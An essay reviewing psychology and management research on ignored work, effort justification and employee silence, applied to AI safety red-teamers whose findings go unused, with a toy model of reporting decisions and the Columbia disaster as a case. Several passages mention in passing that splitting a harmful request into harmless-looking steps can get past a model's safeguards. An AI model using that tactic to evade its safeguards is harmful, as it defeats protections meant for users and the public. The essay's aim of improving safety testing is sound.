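It was Ariely's second retraction. The first was of a 2012 paper on dishonesty that used an insurance company's records, which he denied fabricating. Ariely said a confidential inquiry at Duke University concluded that he had not knowingly falsified the data but should have checked and preserved them more carefully (Ethier, 2026, *Data Colada Accuses Duke's Dan Ariely Of Tampering With Data*). Two more of his papers carry expressions of concern, which are formal warnings from a journal to its readers. One of these, also about dishonesty, appeared in 2008, the same year as the Lego paper.

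None of these notices or analyses covers the letter and Lego experiments. The reported reservation wages also match those calculated from the average number of sheets and the pay schedule, apart from rounding. The main gap in both experiments is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for psychology but believable. In the retracted deadlines study, the gap was 2.5 standard deviations. But invented data could pass both checks, so the case for an effect on effort should rest mainly on experiments that Ariely had no part in.

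### Less careful work

*Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2012) describes the closest thing to a replication of the letter task, on a much larger scale. The researchers hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online jobs. The workers clicked on cells in medical images. The researchers paid them ten cents for the first image and one cent less for each further image, down to two cents. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

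One group of workers were told they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers, and were thanked in the instructions. A second group marked "objects of interest" and got no explanation. A third group also got no explanation, and were told before they started that their work would not be recorded.

In the tumour group, 80.6% of people completed at least one image, compared with 76.2% of those given no explanation and 72.3% of those warned that their labels would not be recorded. The tumour group was also about 23% more likely to complete five or more images, but was not clearly more accurate. The warned group completed as many images as the group given no explanation, but found about 7% fewer of the cells.

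That result is consistent with the letter task, where shredding work that nobody had looked at also made no clear difference to how much people did. Ariely and colleagues could not tell whether it made the students careless, because they would have needed the shredded sheets to check. Chandler and Kapelner kept the labels and found that their workers did become less accurate.

Some of the drop in accuracy may have come from careful workers leaving. Workers could leave as soon as they read the warning, and the most conscientious may have been the most likely to go. The experiment can't separate this effect from workers becoming careless, but an employer would lose accuracy either way.

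In safety testing, a 7% drop in the flaws a tester finds can cause a much larger percentage rise in the flaws she misses. If she would normally find 91 of the 100 flaws in a model but finds 7% fewer, she finds about 85 and misses about 15 instead of 9. Her manager still sees the same number of completed tests.

### Finding out afterwards

People in these experiments knew in advance, or saw as they worked, that their work was pointless. Someone who writes a safety report usually believes it will be useful and learns that it wasn't only after moving on to other work. *When the Meaning of Work Has Disappeared* (Chadi, Jeworrek and Mertins, 2017) comes closest to that situation. It studies temporary workers who had already finished a job when the project it served was unexpectedly cancelled, so the researchers could truthfully tell them about the cancellation.

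The workers then did an unrelated task, and those who had learned that their earlier work was futile put much less effort into the new one. If the same holds at an AI company, ignoring a report on one model could lead its author to test the next model less thoroughly.

The company would also need to know how long the loss lasts. If it fades as the news gets older, a red-teamer might recover before the next release.

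Other workers heard that their earlier work could serve a different purpose. This made up for the disappointment, and the loss of effort disappeared.

Even when managers release a model despite a red-teamer's finding, her report can often be put to another use. Her transcripts can become test cases for the next version or teaching material for new testers. Telling her this would take a minute, but it would have to be true. If she later found that nobody had used the test cases, her work would have been wasted a second time.

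### Recognition and purpose

A red-teamer who submits a report and hears nothing gets no recognition for it, like the students whose sheets went on the stack. She may also suspect that the report served no purpose, but she doesn't know. If her lead thanks her, discusses the finding and explains why the model will be released unchanged, her work is recognized but doesn't achieve its purpose. The same is true if the company accepts her report but never makes the fix.

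Students put in less effort when their work went unacknowledged, and so did temporary workers when they learned that their job had been futile. The tasks and the people were too different to compare the two drops, so the experiments do not show whether an unanswered report does as much damage as an answered but unused one. They do suggest that a polite acknowledgement is only a partial remedy, because the temporary workers who did less had been told what happened to their work.

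In a field experiment, Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2017) varied how meaningful a job was and combined this with monetary rewards and recognition. People worked harder when the job had more meaning. Money also improved their performance, by the same amount whether the job had high or low meaning. Recognition added less when the job already had high meaning. Kosfeld and colleagues suggest that recognition and meaning may act on the same motive.

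If they are right, recognition should help most when a report has gone unused, because the purpose that would otherwise motivate its author is missing. But recognition in their experiment was a reward for performance, which is more than a reply to a message. Praise could also make things worse if a manager tells a tester that her finding was excellent and then ignores it, because she will find it harder to believe that the finding was too weak to act on.

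### When employees ask what their job is for

Short experiments measure effort over minutes or hours, and participants can usually only keep working or stop and collect their money. Employees in a large company can also change teams or resign. In *Meaning at Work* (2024), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues followed 2,976 office staff at a consumer-goods multinational for two years. The company invited a random selection of them to a workshop called "Discover Your Purpose". Participants told each other four important stories from their lives, looked for what the stories had in common, and considered whether their current job fitted it.

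The experiment shows what people do after thinking hard about whether their job serves anything they care about. People whose reports are ignored might ask themselves the same question, but nobody threw away these employees' work, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of unused reports.

Attending the workshop raised the monthly departure rate by 0.7 percentage points, to 88% above the rate among employees who weren't invited. The extra departures came within six months, and the increase was twice as large among the weakest performers. More people also moved sideways into other jobs in the company during the first year.

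Managers rated the performance of those who stayed 3.9% higher, and a smaller set of sales staff also sold more. Part of the improvement came from weak performers leaving. To estimate how much, Ashraf and colleagues added everyone who had left back into the data with an assumed low score, at the 15th percentile for their country. The gain shrank to 1.9%, so at least about half of it came from the remaining staff doing better work.

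A company could misread that pattern in a safety team. If some researchers resign over an ignored report and the others decide the job is still worthwhile, the average effort of those who remain may hold steady or even rise. Managers might then conclude that ignoring reports did no harm, even though the team might have lost its best testers.

Among the low performers, the highest paid either left or came to find more meaning in their work. A 2025 version of the paper by Ashraf and colleagues again reports that well-paid employees who found little meaning in their work left.

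### Would safety staff react in the same way?

Chandler and Kapelner expect their results to apply to temporary work and piecework, and warn that they do not easily carry over to long-term employment. A salaried red-teamer may keep working carefully even when a particular report is not acted on, because she has a career, colleagues and a professional reputation to think about.

She also cannot stop when the pay gets too low. The students could end the session after any sheet, so they did fewer sheets when they lost interest. A red-teamer has to fill her working hours and produce tests for each release. If she loses interest, the quality of her work is more likely to drop, as it did among the online workers who knew that nobody would record their labels. She might run the standard attacks and skip unusual ones, such as splitting a break-in into twenty harmless requests. Nobody could have ordered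 the red-teamer in the earlier example to try that, or would have noticed if she hadn't.

Safety testing also depends heavily on skill, which is a reason to expect more damage. In the Lego experiment, fast builders produced much more than slow ones only when their work was not taken apart. If that result holds for expert work, a company that ignores reports would lose the most from its best testers. But the result is weak evidence about specialists, because it comes from two groups of 20 students doing a task that any of them could do, and building Lego quickly is not much like breaking AI systems.

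Kosfeld and colleagues found that money raised effort by the same amount whether a job had much meaning or little. If so, a generous salary would raise a tester's effort in general but would not reduce the drop after an ignored report. Skilled people do sometimes accept money in place of meaning. Chandler and Kapelner cite research by the economist Scott Stern on job offers to recent PhD graduates, which found that scientists wanted higher pay to take private-sector research jobs with less intellectual freedom and less recognition from other scientists. A safety researcher who knowingly made that trade may be less upset by an ignored report than one who took the job to prevent a disaster.

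Commitment to the goal is the hardest difference to judge. Ariely and colleagues deliberately studied work with almost no meaning, and left aside occupations such as medicine and teaching. Safety staff start with much more purpose than someone looking for pairs of letters, so they have more to lose, but a single ignored report takes away only a small part of that purpose. The danger they joined the company to reduce is still there, and the company may fix the next problem they report. The students in the shredded condition had no such hope, because they knew that every further sheet would be shredded too.

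A committed person may also respond by pressing harder, as Andrew Harris and Shane Jones did at Microsoft. Effort justification, the tendency to value something more because one has worked for it, could lead others to do the same. But the extra effort may go into arguing for the old finding instead of looking for new ones, in which case the company still loses testing even though the tester is working more.

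The experiments also did not repeat the experience over months, and no participant saw some of their work used and some not, as safety staff do. An occasional success might be enough to keep people careful, or each disappointment might discourage them more than the last once they begin to see a pattern.

Staff are likely to take less care after a report is ignored, at least if they believe that their reports rarely change anything. The size of the effect is unknown. The drop of a quarter in the letter experiment is probably too high an estimate for salaried professionals. The 7% loss of accuracy comes from a far larger sample, but from people earning cents for each image.

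An AI company could measure this effect by planting known flaws in test versions of its models and recording how many each tester finds in the weeks after one of their reports is fixed, refused or left unanswered. Comparing testers with one another would be misleading, because weaker testers probably have more of their findings refused. Comparing each tester's results with their own earlier ones would partly solve this problem. The company could also send prompt personal replies to a random selection of low-priority reports, handle the rest as usual, and check whether the testers who got the replies find more of the planted flaws.

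## Can effort already spent keep people committed?

Experiments on unused work suggest that a tester whose report changes nothing will take less care over the next one. But according to effort justification, an older idea in social psychology, the work she has already done might make her more attached to that work or to her employer. If that effect is strong, a company could ignore its safety staff for years without losing them.

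### How effort could change a person's mind

Effort justification is an application of cognitive dissonance theory, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. Two thoughts are dissonant if one implies the opposite of the other. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, gives the example of a man who speaks out against animal cruelty at dinner while eating a steak. According to the theory, such a conflict is unpleasant, and people try to end it by changing one of the thoughts. The diner could give up steak, but he might find it easier to decide that ethical farming does the animals no real harm.

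When someone has put in effort, the conflict is between "I worked hard for this" and "this is not worth much". Suppose a red-teamer has spent three weeks on a finding. She can't take that time back, and the harder the work was, the less she can believe it was easy. Her remaining option is to think more highly of whatever she worked for, so the theory predicts that her opinion of it will rise with the effort.

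Everyday observation can't confirm this, because people also work harder for things they already value. Aronson and Mills, in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), avoided this problem by assigning the effort at random. They recruited 63 college women for group discussions about the psychology of sex. A third joined without any test. Another third first had to read aloud five mildly sexual words to the experimenter, and the rest had to read aloud twelve obscene words and two explicit passages from novels. The experimenter told everyone who took the test that she had passed.

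Each woman then listened over headphones to what she believed was her new group. It was a recording about the sexual behaviour of animals, which the researchers had made as dull as they could. Women who had read the obscene material gave the recording and its speakers an average of 195.3 points out of 255, against 171.1 from those who had read the mild words (p < 0.05). The mild test made no clear difference compared with no test. With only 21 women in each group, the true effect of the severe test could be anything from a few points to about 45.

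The obscene reading might have worked in other ways, for instance by exciting the women or leading them to expect livelier meetings later. To rule out such explanations, Gerard and Mathewson used electric shocks instead of the reading in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966). Some students took the shocks to join a group, while others took them as part of what seemed to be a separate study. Severe shocks led to higher ratings of a dull discussion only among the students who had taken them to join.

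Every woman who took the test in the 1959 experiment was admitted to the group. Her situation would be closer to that of someone whose report was ignored if she had read out the obscene passages and then been turned away, or had joined and found that nobody ever replied to her.

### Lego sets built and taken apart

In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) asked whether effort still adds value when it comes to nothing. People who had assembled a plain black IKEA storage box offered 78 cents for it on average, while people who had only inspected a ready-made one offered 48 cents.

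In the experiment most relevant to ignored reports, 118 students worked in pairs with Lego sets of 10 to 12 pieces. Some received a finished model, some built one, and some built one and then took it apart. Each student then bid on their own set and their partner's, and the higher bidder for each set paid and took it home.

| Condition | Average bid for own set | Average bid for partner's set | Difference |
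|---|---|---|---|
| Received ready-built | 32¢ | 26¢ | 6¢ |
| Built | 84¢ | 42¢ | 42¢ |
| Built, then taken apart | 43¢ | 29¢ | 14¢ |

Only the students who built a set and left it standing clearly preferred their own. Those who took theirs apart had handled it longer and done more work, and could have rebuilt it in minutes. Effort justification alone predicts that they would value their sets at least as much. Norton and colleagues conclude that effort adds value only when it leads to successful completion.

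The Lego result is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. The reported statistics imply that the 28-cent gap between the last two differences has a standard error of about 18 cents, so chance could explain it. A further experiment with 39 people strengthens the case somewhat. Those who finished a storage box bid $1.46 for it, while those the researchers stopped two steps early bid 59 cents.

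How this applies to an ignored report depends on what its author considers the finished job. The students valued models that nobody had used, so a red-teamer who sees her job as finding and documenting flaws may go on valuing a complete report that nobody has acted on. If she sees her job as making the release safer, the report is more like a box with two steps left to assemble, and her work stays unfinished if the company accepts the report but never makes the fix. If the company releases a fix and later removes it, her position is closer to that of the students who took their models apart, except that somebody else has undone her work.

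Dan Ariely is one of the three researchers behind these experiments, and some of his other work has been doubted, so confirmation by others is important here. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) supported the basic effect and attributed it to a feeling of ownership. *When labor leads to persuasion* (Pelled, 2023) cites both the original and that replication for the finding that failure or destruction weakens the effect. It also cites studies that extended the effect to presentations and software, which are closer to a safety report than a storage box is.

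### How well the theory has held up

The evidence for effort justification is weaker than its fame suggests. Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, repeated the 1959 experiment with 70 people and gave about half of them a reward after the initiation. The effect of a severe initiation depended on whether people had received the reward, but each combination of initiation and reward had only about 18 people, too few to measure the effect precisely.

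Researchers have tested the related idea that people use effort as a guide to quality and will, for example, rate a poem more highly if they believe it took longer to write. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated two of the original experiments in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* and got mixed results.

The largest test of dissonance theory concerns a different prediction, known as induced compliance. It holds that people who freely choose to argue for something they don't believe will come to believe it, because they cannot blame anyone else for what they said. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues recruited 4,898 participants through 39 laboratories in 19 countries for *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024). Two groups of students wrote in favour of an unpopular policy at their university, usually higher tuition fees. The experimenters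 reminded only one of these groups that they were free to refuse. A third group wrote about other topics.

The reminder made no difference. Both groups that argued for the policy moved about one point towards it on a nine-point scale, while people who wrote about something else moved half a point. Vaidis and colleagues modelled their study on an experiment in which the reported effect of choice was very large, but that experiment had only 30 participants.

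Writing against their own view changed the students' opinions a little, though perhaps not because of dissonance. They may have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments. They also reported more discomfort than the students with a neutral topic, as dissonance theory predicts. But in the group free to refuse, the more uncomfortable students ended up less favourable to the policy. If discomfort were driving the change, they should have ended up more favourable. However, strong opponents of the policy may have been both more uncomfortable and harder to persuade.

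Critics replied that even the students without the reminder had felt fairly free to refuse, so the experiment had no true low-choice group. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that researchers had claimed support for the theory from several earlier studies whose participants felt equally free to refuse. They also listed about a hundred earlier induced-compliance experiments, most with fewer than 25 people per condition.

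Sleegers and colleagues say they have not disproved dissonance theory, and their experiment did not test effort justification. But the 1959 initiation experiment comes from the same period and used similarly small groups, and nobody appears to have replicated it on a comparable scale. Effort justification is plausible, but nobody knows how large the effect is.

### What an ignored tester might come to value

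No published study appears to have tested effort justification on AI safety staff, so applying it to them is inference. Their effort might lead people whose reports are ignored to value the finding, the employer or the decision to ignore the finding, and they would behave quite differently in each case.

The theory most directly suggests that effort would make the red-teamer value her finding more. In the shock experiment, suffering raised the value only of what people had suffered for, and she worked on her transcripts to get a flaw fixed. In another experiment by Norton and colleagues, people who folded origami animals offered 23 cents for their own, while other people would pay only 5. A separate group of folders expected others to value their work about as highly as they did. A red-teamer might likewise overrate the flaw she found and assume that her lead sees it as she does. She would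 then take a refusal to fix it as bad faith when it was an honest disagreement about severity.

Someone in this position would keep working hard, but mostly on the old flaw. She would report it fully, perhaps with some exaggeration, and stay as long as she thought a fix was possible. Andrew Harris, who pressed Microsoft about a login flaw for most of four years, fits this description. But he was right that the flaw was dangerous, which gave him good reason to persist even without dissonance. Research on escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more resources into a failing course because one chose it, also predicts such persistence. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found only partial support for a classic 1976 experiment on that tendency.

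To feel a need to justify the employer, a person must have put effort into belonging to the company, which might mean a gruelling hiring process, a move across the world or years of long hours. Weeks spent on a report are not effort of this kind. Someone who has made that effort has a motive to believe that the company is basically responsible and that its managers had reasons they could not share. She would stay and keep working. She would probably keep reporting too, though in milder terms, because an alarming report would conflict with her good opinion of the company. From her behaviour, she would be hard to tell apart from a colleague who stays only because she would lose too much by leaving, for example unvested shares.

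The red-teamer might also come to agree with the decision to ignore her. The effort she spent makes this less likely, because accepting that the flaw never mattered would mean accepting that she wasted three weeks. But the conflict between "this release is dangerous" and "I work for the people who released it" could push her towards agreeing. A manager might add to the pressure by asking her to draft the paragraph explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. She would then be in much the same position as the students who wrote in favour of higher fees, whose opinions shifted slightly.

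Agreeing with the decision may be the most dangerous of the three for the company, because she would stop looking for similar flaws and stop mentioning any she came across. This would not count as silence in research on speaking up, because she would no longer have a concern to withhold. She would stay, and she would say she was satisfied in a staff survey. But if her managers gave good reasons, she may have changed her mind because they were right.

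| What changes | Effort | Candour | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| She values the finding more | High, but mostly on the old flaw | Full about that flaw, possibly exaggerated | Stays while a fix seems possible |
| She values the employer more | Holds up | Keeps reporting, in milder terms | Stays |
| She comes to agree with the decision | Falls for flaws of that kind | Drops flaws of that kind | Stays |
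| Unused work discourages her | Falls for flaws of every kind | No direct prediction | Leaves sooner if she has other options |

People can experience both effort justification and discouragement. The experiments on unused work measured how much people did next, while Aronson and Mills collected ratings and Norton and colleagues collected bids. Those ratings and bids don't show whether anyone would have worked harder afterwards. A red-teamer could be very proud of a finding that was ignored and still put less effort into the next one.

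### How to tell the explanations apart

Planting flaws for a tester to find could show whether she takes less care after managers decide not to act on a report, and could also separate some of these explanations. Suppose the report said that the model helps with break-ins when the request is split into harmless-looking steps. If she then misses more planted flaws of every kind, seeing her work go unused has probably discouraged her. If she misses or leaves out only the flaws that involve split-up requests, she has probably accepted the decision. The model's logs would show whether she never found a flaw or triggered it and left it out of her report.

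Accepting the decision might also just mean that she has learned what her managers want. To check, the company could ask her to confidentially rate the severity of some anonymous transcripts before and after the refusal. If she still rates split-up break-ins as severe but no longer reports them, she has given up on her managers without changing her mind.

Testing whether effort makes people overrate their findings or their employer is harder, because testers spend more time on flaws they already consider serious. The company would have to assign effort at random, as Aronson and Mills did, for instance by giving some testers a slow manual method and others an automated tool for finding the same flaw. If the testers who used the slow method rated an ignored flaw as more severe than the others did, or rated the company more highly, effort justification would be the likely reason. The company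 would also have to record who resigned before the final ratings, since those who stayed might have had a higher opinion of the company from the start.

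## Do people stop reporting after they have been ignored?

A tester whose managers ignored one finding can decide not to tell them about the next, even if she is still proud of the first. Few researchers have followed employees for long enough to see how often this happens. Rosen, in *Encouraging Voice Over Time*, a column of research-based advice for managers, found far more research on what makes people speak up once than on what they do after hearing the answer. In the few studies that exist, employees spoke up more after a manager endorsed their idea and less after a manager rejected it. Rejection was particularly painful for employees who intended to stay, because they cared about the organisation's success. Employees whose reports are ignored could therefore stay at the company but report less.

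Those studies cover ideas of every kind, from new products to safety problems, so they are only a rough guide to warnings. They also don't show why people stop speaking up. Someone may think that another report would change nothing (futility) or that it would get them into trouble (fear). *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) uses the field's terms for these, "acquiescent" silence for futility and "quiescent" silence for fear. In both cases the manager receives no report, but a promise not to punish anyone addresses only fear.

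### The reasons people give

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 people who worked full time in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries while taking a part-time business degree. Of the 40, 34 had at some point felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses that they thought was important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

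Twelve of the 40 feared being labelled a "troublemaker", "complainer" or similar, and eleven feared damaging a relationship they depended on. Ten thought speaking up would make no difference. Nine feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion, and eight worried about harming somebody else. Most gave more than one reason, so the numbers overlap.

Only one more interviewee cited futility than punishment as a reason for staying silent. If fear also includes the fear of a bad reputation or a damaged relationship, fear was clearly the more common reason in these interviews. People who feared being labeled mostly worried that colleagues would stop trusting them and leave them out of discussions, and that without cooperation they could no longer do their jobs well. A red-teamer who needs engineers to explain how a system works depends on colleagues in the same way, and she may be holding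 up their release.

In other surveys, futility was a more common reason for silence than fear. In the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, 26% of respondents said they had withheld problems or ideas because raising them seemed futile, and 20% because they feared personal consequences. In a large multinational company, futility was 1.8 times as common as fear as a reason for keeping ideas from a direct supervisor. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* quotes both findings from an article co-written by Ethan Burris, a management researcher at the University of Texas.

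The surveys and the interviews may disagree less than they seem. "Personal consequences" suggests being fired or passed over for promotion, so an employee who mainly worries about looking like a complainer might not choose that answer. People may also find it easier to say their managers don't listen than to admit they were afraid, which would make futility look more common than it is. As Milliken and colleagues point out, business students probably like to see themselves as able to speak up.

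Evidence from hospitals and governments is closer to safety work, because their staff report errors and wrongdoing rather than only making suggestions. Sue Evans and colleagues surveyed doctors and nurses in South Australia for *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (2006). Lack of feedback was the most common barrier to reporting incidents in both groups, and more than half of each group named it. A hospital may fix a problem without telling the nurse who reported it, but it is hard for her to distinguish this from being ignored.

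The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal employees from unfair treatment, asked them what would matter in deciding whether to report wrongdoing. According to its report *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), whether their agency would act mattered more to them than any unpleasant consequence for themselves, and saving lives mattered more than punishment or reward. The employees were predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly. They also have legal protection against retaliation, so fear of retaliation may matter more in a private company.

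This evidence does not show whether people more often stay silent because they think reporting is futile or because they are afraid, and the answer probably differs between workplaces. But futility is common enough that a company cannot assume fear alone explains why its safety team raises few concerns.

### Feeling powerless

Both reasons may come from a person's position in the company. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* (2014) summarises a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees across many industries, all run by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan. People who felt they had little power relative to others at work were more likely to withhold important information, but much of this effect went away when they saw their supervisor as open to input.

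In a comment reprinted in NYU Stern's *Research in the News*, Morrison said that people with a low sense of power ask "why bother?" because they are less confident and less optimistic, and so less likely to believe that speaking up will make a difference. Milliken and colleagues add that junior employees are also likely to see the dangers of speaking up as more probable, because they have less protection if a conversation goes badly.

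Having a report ignored may make someone feel less powerful. If a tester believed that a well-documented finding could delay a release, and the release goes ahead without comment, she may conclude that she has less influence than she thought. The experiment by Morrison and colleagues makes it more plausible that this would affect what she reports next, but it tested people's sense of power, not their reaction to being ignored.

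An approachable team lead could help, at least for a while, but she may have no say over the release. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* describes research on managers who are "go-betweens" and cannot act on what employees tell them. Such managers often stop asking for input, because asking creates an expectation that they will act on it. A lead who has passed ten findings up to an advisory group and heard nothing back may no longer ask her testers whether anything else is worrying them. The testers then think she is uninterested, when in fact she has given up on getting a response, shortly before they do.

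### Speaking up and holding back

People who speak up more at work tend to hold back only slightly less. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined the results of earlier studies and found a correlation of −0.15 between voice (speaking up) and silence (withholding), where −1 would mean that they were exact opposites. This means that differences in how much people speak up account for about 2% of the differences in how much they withhold.

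A tester either reports a finding or doesn't, so voice and silence are opposites for any one finding. Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a summary of the paper, explains that this is no longer true when researchers add up many issues over time. A red-teamer who reported ten flaws in a month but kept quiet about an eleventh, in a safeguard her own lead designed, would score high on both voice and silence. A colleague who found no flaws that month would score low on both.

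Sherf and colleagues argue that people speak up and stay silent for different reasons. People speak up to make something happen, so whether they do should depend mainly on how much impact they think they have. Staying silent is a way to avoid harm, so it should depend mainly on psychological safety, or how safe they feel speaking up. The combined results of 162 papers fit this account.

| | Share of predicted differences in voice | Share of predicted differences in silence |
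|---|---|---|
| Perceived impact | 67% | 11% |
| Psychological safety | 28% | 85% |

The percentages, which come from Psych Safety, are shares of only the differences that the researchers' model could predict. Most of the variation in how outspoken employees are may be unexplained. The evidence on silence is also thinner, with roughly 12,500 respondents compared with more than 50,000 for voice.

Most of those papers only measured beliefs and behaviour, so speaking up could also lead people to believe that it works. Sherf and colleagues tested this by surveying people repeatedly over six months. Adi Gaskell's *Why People Don’t Always Speak Up At Work* reports a sample of 405 employees from several companies. People's beliefs in one month were related to how much they spoke up or held back later, but speaking up and holding back did not predict later beliefs. That makes the reverse explanation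 less likely. Something else could still have changed both beliefs and behaviour, such as a new manager who encouraged people to talk and also acted on what they said.

These results are hard to reconcile with the surveys. If a quarter of employees keep quiet because speaking up seems pointless, perceived impact should be closely related to silence, but it accounts for only 11% of the predicted differences. How people understand the question may explain part of this. Someone who keeps quiet out of fear knows that she is hiding something, but someone who has concluded that nobody cares about minor flaws may stop writing them up without considering that withholding. She would score low on voice, where perceived impact does matter, rather than high on silence. Lainidi and colleagues raise another possibility, that the questionnaires themselves produce some of the difference between voice and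 silence.

If Sherf and colleagues are right, a company that has ignored its testers for a year cannot expect them to start reporting again just because it promises not to retaliate. The promise makes reporting safer but no more useful. A tester who stopped because nothing changed, rather than out of fear, needs some sign that managers now use her reports. Similarly, a company that fixes most of the flaws its testers report may still never hear that a senior researcher's favourite safeguard doesn't work, if testers are afraid to say so.

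The number of reports testers file would also be a poor measure of how they are doing. Lainidi and colleagues combined 84 studies with about 35,000 participants and found that burnout (exhaustion and detachment from work) was more closely related to silence (a correlation of 0.43) than to speaking up (−0.28). Withholding concerns may exhaust people, or exhaustion may leave them without the energy for a difficult conversation. Either way, the tester who files the most reports could be one of the most exhausted if she is also withholding the findings that trouble her most.

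### An illustration with numbers

A simple model with invented numbers can show how a reasonable person could go from reporting everything to reporting very little.

Suppose a red-teamer reports a finding if p × B exceeds c. Here p is the probability she thinks there is of managers acting on her report, B is how much good she thinks a fix would do, and c is the burden of reporting in time, awkwardness and risk. A typical minor finding has a B of 10, and c is always 3.5.

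She starts with p at 0.5, and how fast she changes her mind depends on how firmly she holds that belief. Here she begins as if she had already seen two reports acted on and two ignored, which statisticians call a Beta(2,2) prior. Each new report adds one to the matching count, and p is the number acted on divided by the total. After one ignored report, p is 2 out of 5, or 0.4. After two, it is 2 out of 6, or about 0.33.

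| Ignored reports so far | p | p × B for a minor finding (B = 10) | p × B for a serious finding (B = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5.0, reports | 10.0, reports |
| 1 | 0.40 | 4.0, reports | 8.0, reports |
| 2 | 0.33 | 3.3, stays quiet | 6.7, reports |
| 7 | 0.18 | 1.8, stays quiet | 3.6, reports |
| 8 | 0.17 | 1.7, stays quiet | 3.3, stays quiet |

She stops reporting minor findings after managers have ignored two of her reports, and serious ones after they have ignored eight in all. A manager who looks only at the serious findings would not notice the change for a long time, and might think the lack of minor ones meant the model had become safer.

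She may also have stopped for no good reason. Suppose managers act on half of all reports, as she believed at the start, and which half is a matter of luck. One tester in four will have her first two reports ignored. That tester will think the managers are less responsive than they are, and she won't learn otherwise from minor findings because she no longer reports them. Even if the managers hired more engineers and began fixing everything, her estimate would stay at 0.33.

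Only a serious finding can correct it. If she reports one and the managers act on it, p rises to 3 out of 7, or 0.43, and minor findings are worth reporting again. In a well-tested product, she might wait months for a finding that serious.

Testers can also learn from what happens to their coworkers' reports. Of the 34 people who told Milliken and colleagues about keeping quiet, 26 suggested that their coworkers knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. One man at an electronics firm said he and all his coworkers were frustrated by a system that didn't work properly, and that "nobody in Texas is responding". If testers give a coworker's ignored report as much weight as their own, two ignored reports could stop a whole team from reporting minor findings, including people who have never reported one. They would probably give it somewhat less weight, since they can tell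 themselves that the coworker's finding was weak.

#### Where protection helps in the model

In the model, a promise of protection from retaliation might still work if fear is part of the burden of reporting. After two ignored reports, a minor finding is worth 3.3 to the red-teamer, but the burden of reporting it is 3.5, so she stays silent. If that burden is entirely the work of writing the report, protection changes nothing. But if half of it is fear of annoying the product team, removing that fear lowers the burden to 1.75, and she starts reporting minor findings again even though she still doubts that anyone will act.

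Fear can add to the effect of futility. A tester who has little hope that a report will be acted on may still make the effort to report, but not if reporting is also risky. Sherf and colleagues' results suggest that fear usually matters less than futility in deciding to speak up, but these are averages across many kinds of workplace, and a particular safety team might be different.

#### What the model leaves out

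Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to stay silent to a calculation like multiplying p by B, but warn that this leaves out the emotions that also influence real people. Frightened people more easily remember things that confirm their fear, so they may overestimate the danger of reporting. In the model, this would raise the cost of reporting even though nothing new had happened.

The model also treats every ignored report alike, although a refusal with reasons should lower p only for findings of that kind. A red-teamer who gets no reply, by contrast, might conclude that managers don't care about break-ins, or that they don't care about any findings. An earlier theory cited by Milliken and colleagues predicts the worse outcome, that people who repeatedly feel that speaking up is futile become apathetic and withdraw.

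If a flaw is so small that no sensible manager would ever fix it, a tester who stops reporting it saves her own time and an engineer's. But she may underestimate B, as Microsoft's response team did with Andrew Harris's login flaw, and nobody can check her estimate if she doesn't report the finding. Several minor findings may also have a common cause that nobody can see from any one of them. If four testers each notice that the model reveals slightly too much when a request is split into pieces, and none of them thinks it worth reporting, the company doesn't learn that splitting up requests gets past its safeguards in general.

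### Telling managers only part of it

People can keep reporting but leave things out. For example, a tester who has to write a report for every release can include less than she knows.

A safety employee whose reports have been ignored might understate the severity of a flaw, calling it "moderate" when she would have called it "severe" a year ago. People dislike delivering bad news, a tendency psychologists call the "mum effect", and it seems to get stronger when the news goes up a hierarchy. Milliken and colleagues cite several studies from the 1960s and 1970s in which subordinates played down negative information to their superiors. Employees appeared most likely to do this when they wanted promotion or did not trust their supervisor, though the evidence was inconsistent.

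Being ignored might also lead a tester to exaggerate her reports rather than soften them. If managers acted on only the most alarming reports last year, she has a reason to make this year's sound more alarming. That would also make her reports less candid, and managers who noticed would have grounds to discount everything she wrote. The older studies offer little support for this because they looked for softening, but it follows from the same reasoning about what gets a response.

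Narrower testing is harder to spot than withheld concerns. If a tester stops trying the kinds of attack she expects managers to dismiss, her report will still be honest about everything she found, so a questionnaire about withheld concerns would not detect the change.

A tester who has been ignored may also tell only her peers about a problem. Interviewees in several companies told Milliken and colleagues that their peers knew about a problem that never reached senior management. A tester may say over lunch that the safeguards are hopeless, but write in her report that they have "some limitations". Telling her colleagues makes her feel better and probably makes them more cynical, but they can't change the release.

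The best-known case of a warning that stopped just short of the managers is the space shuttle Columbia. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer at the centre of the case, spoke up at first, although NYU Stern lists the disaster among those in which people knew of a serious problem and stayed silent. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's left wing during launch. Rocha asked for outside help in getting pictures of the wing in orbit so that engineers could look for damage. Then he learned that the shuttle's managers were not going to request any pictures.

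He wrote an email calling that decision wrong and close to irresponsible, and citing the NASA posters that urged staff to speak up if something was not safe. He showed the email to a colleague but did not send it. On 1 February the damaged wing failed as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

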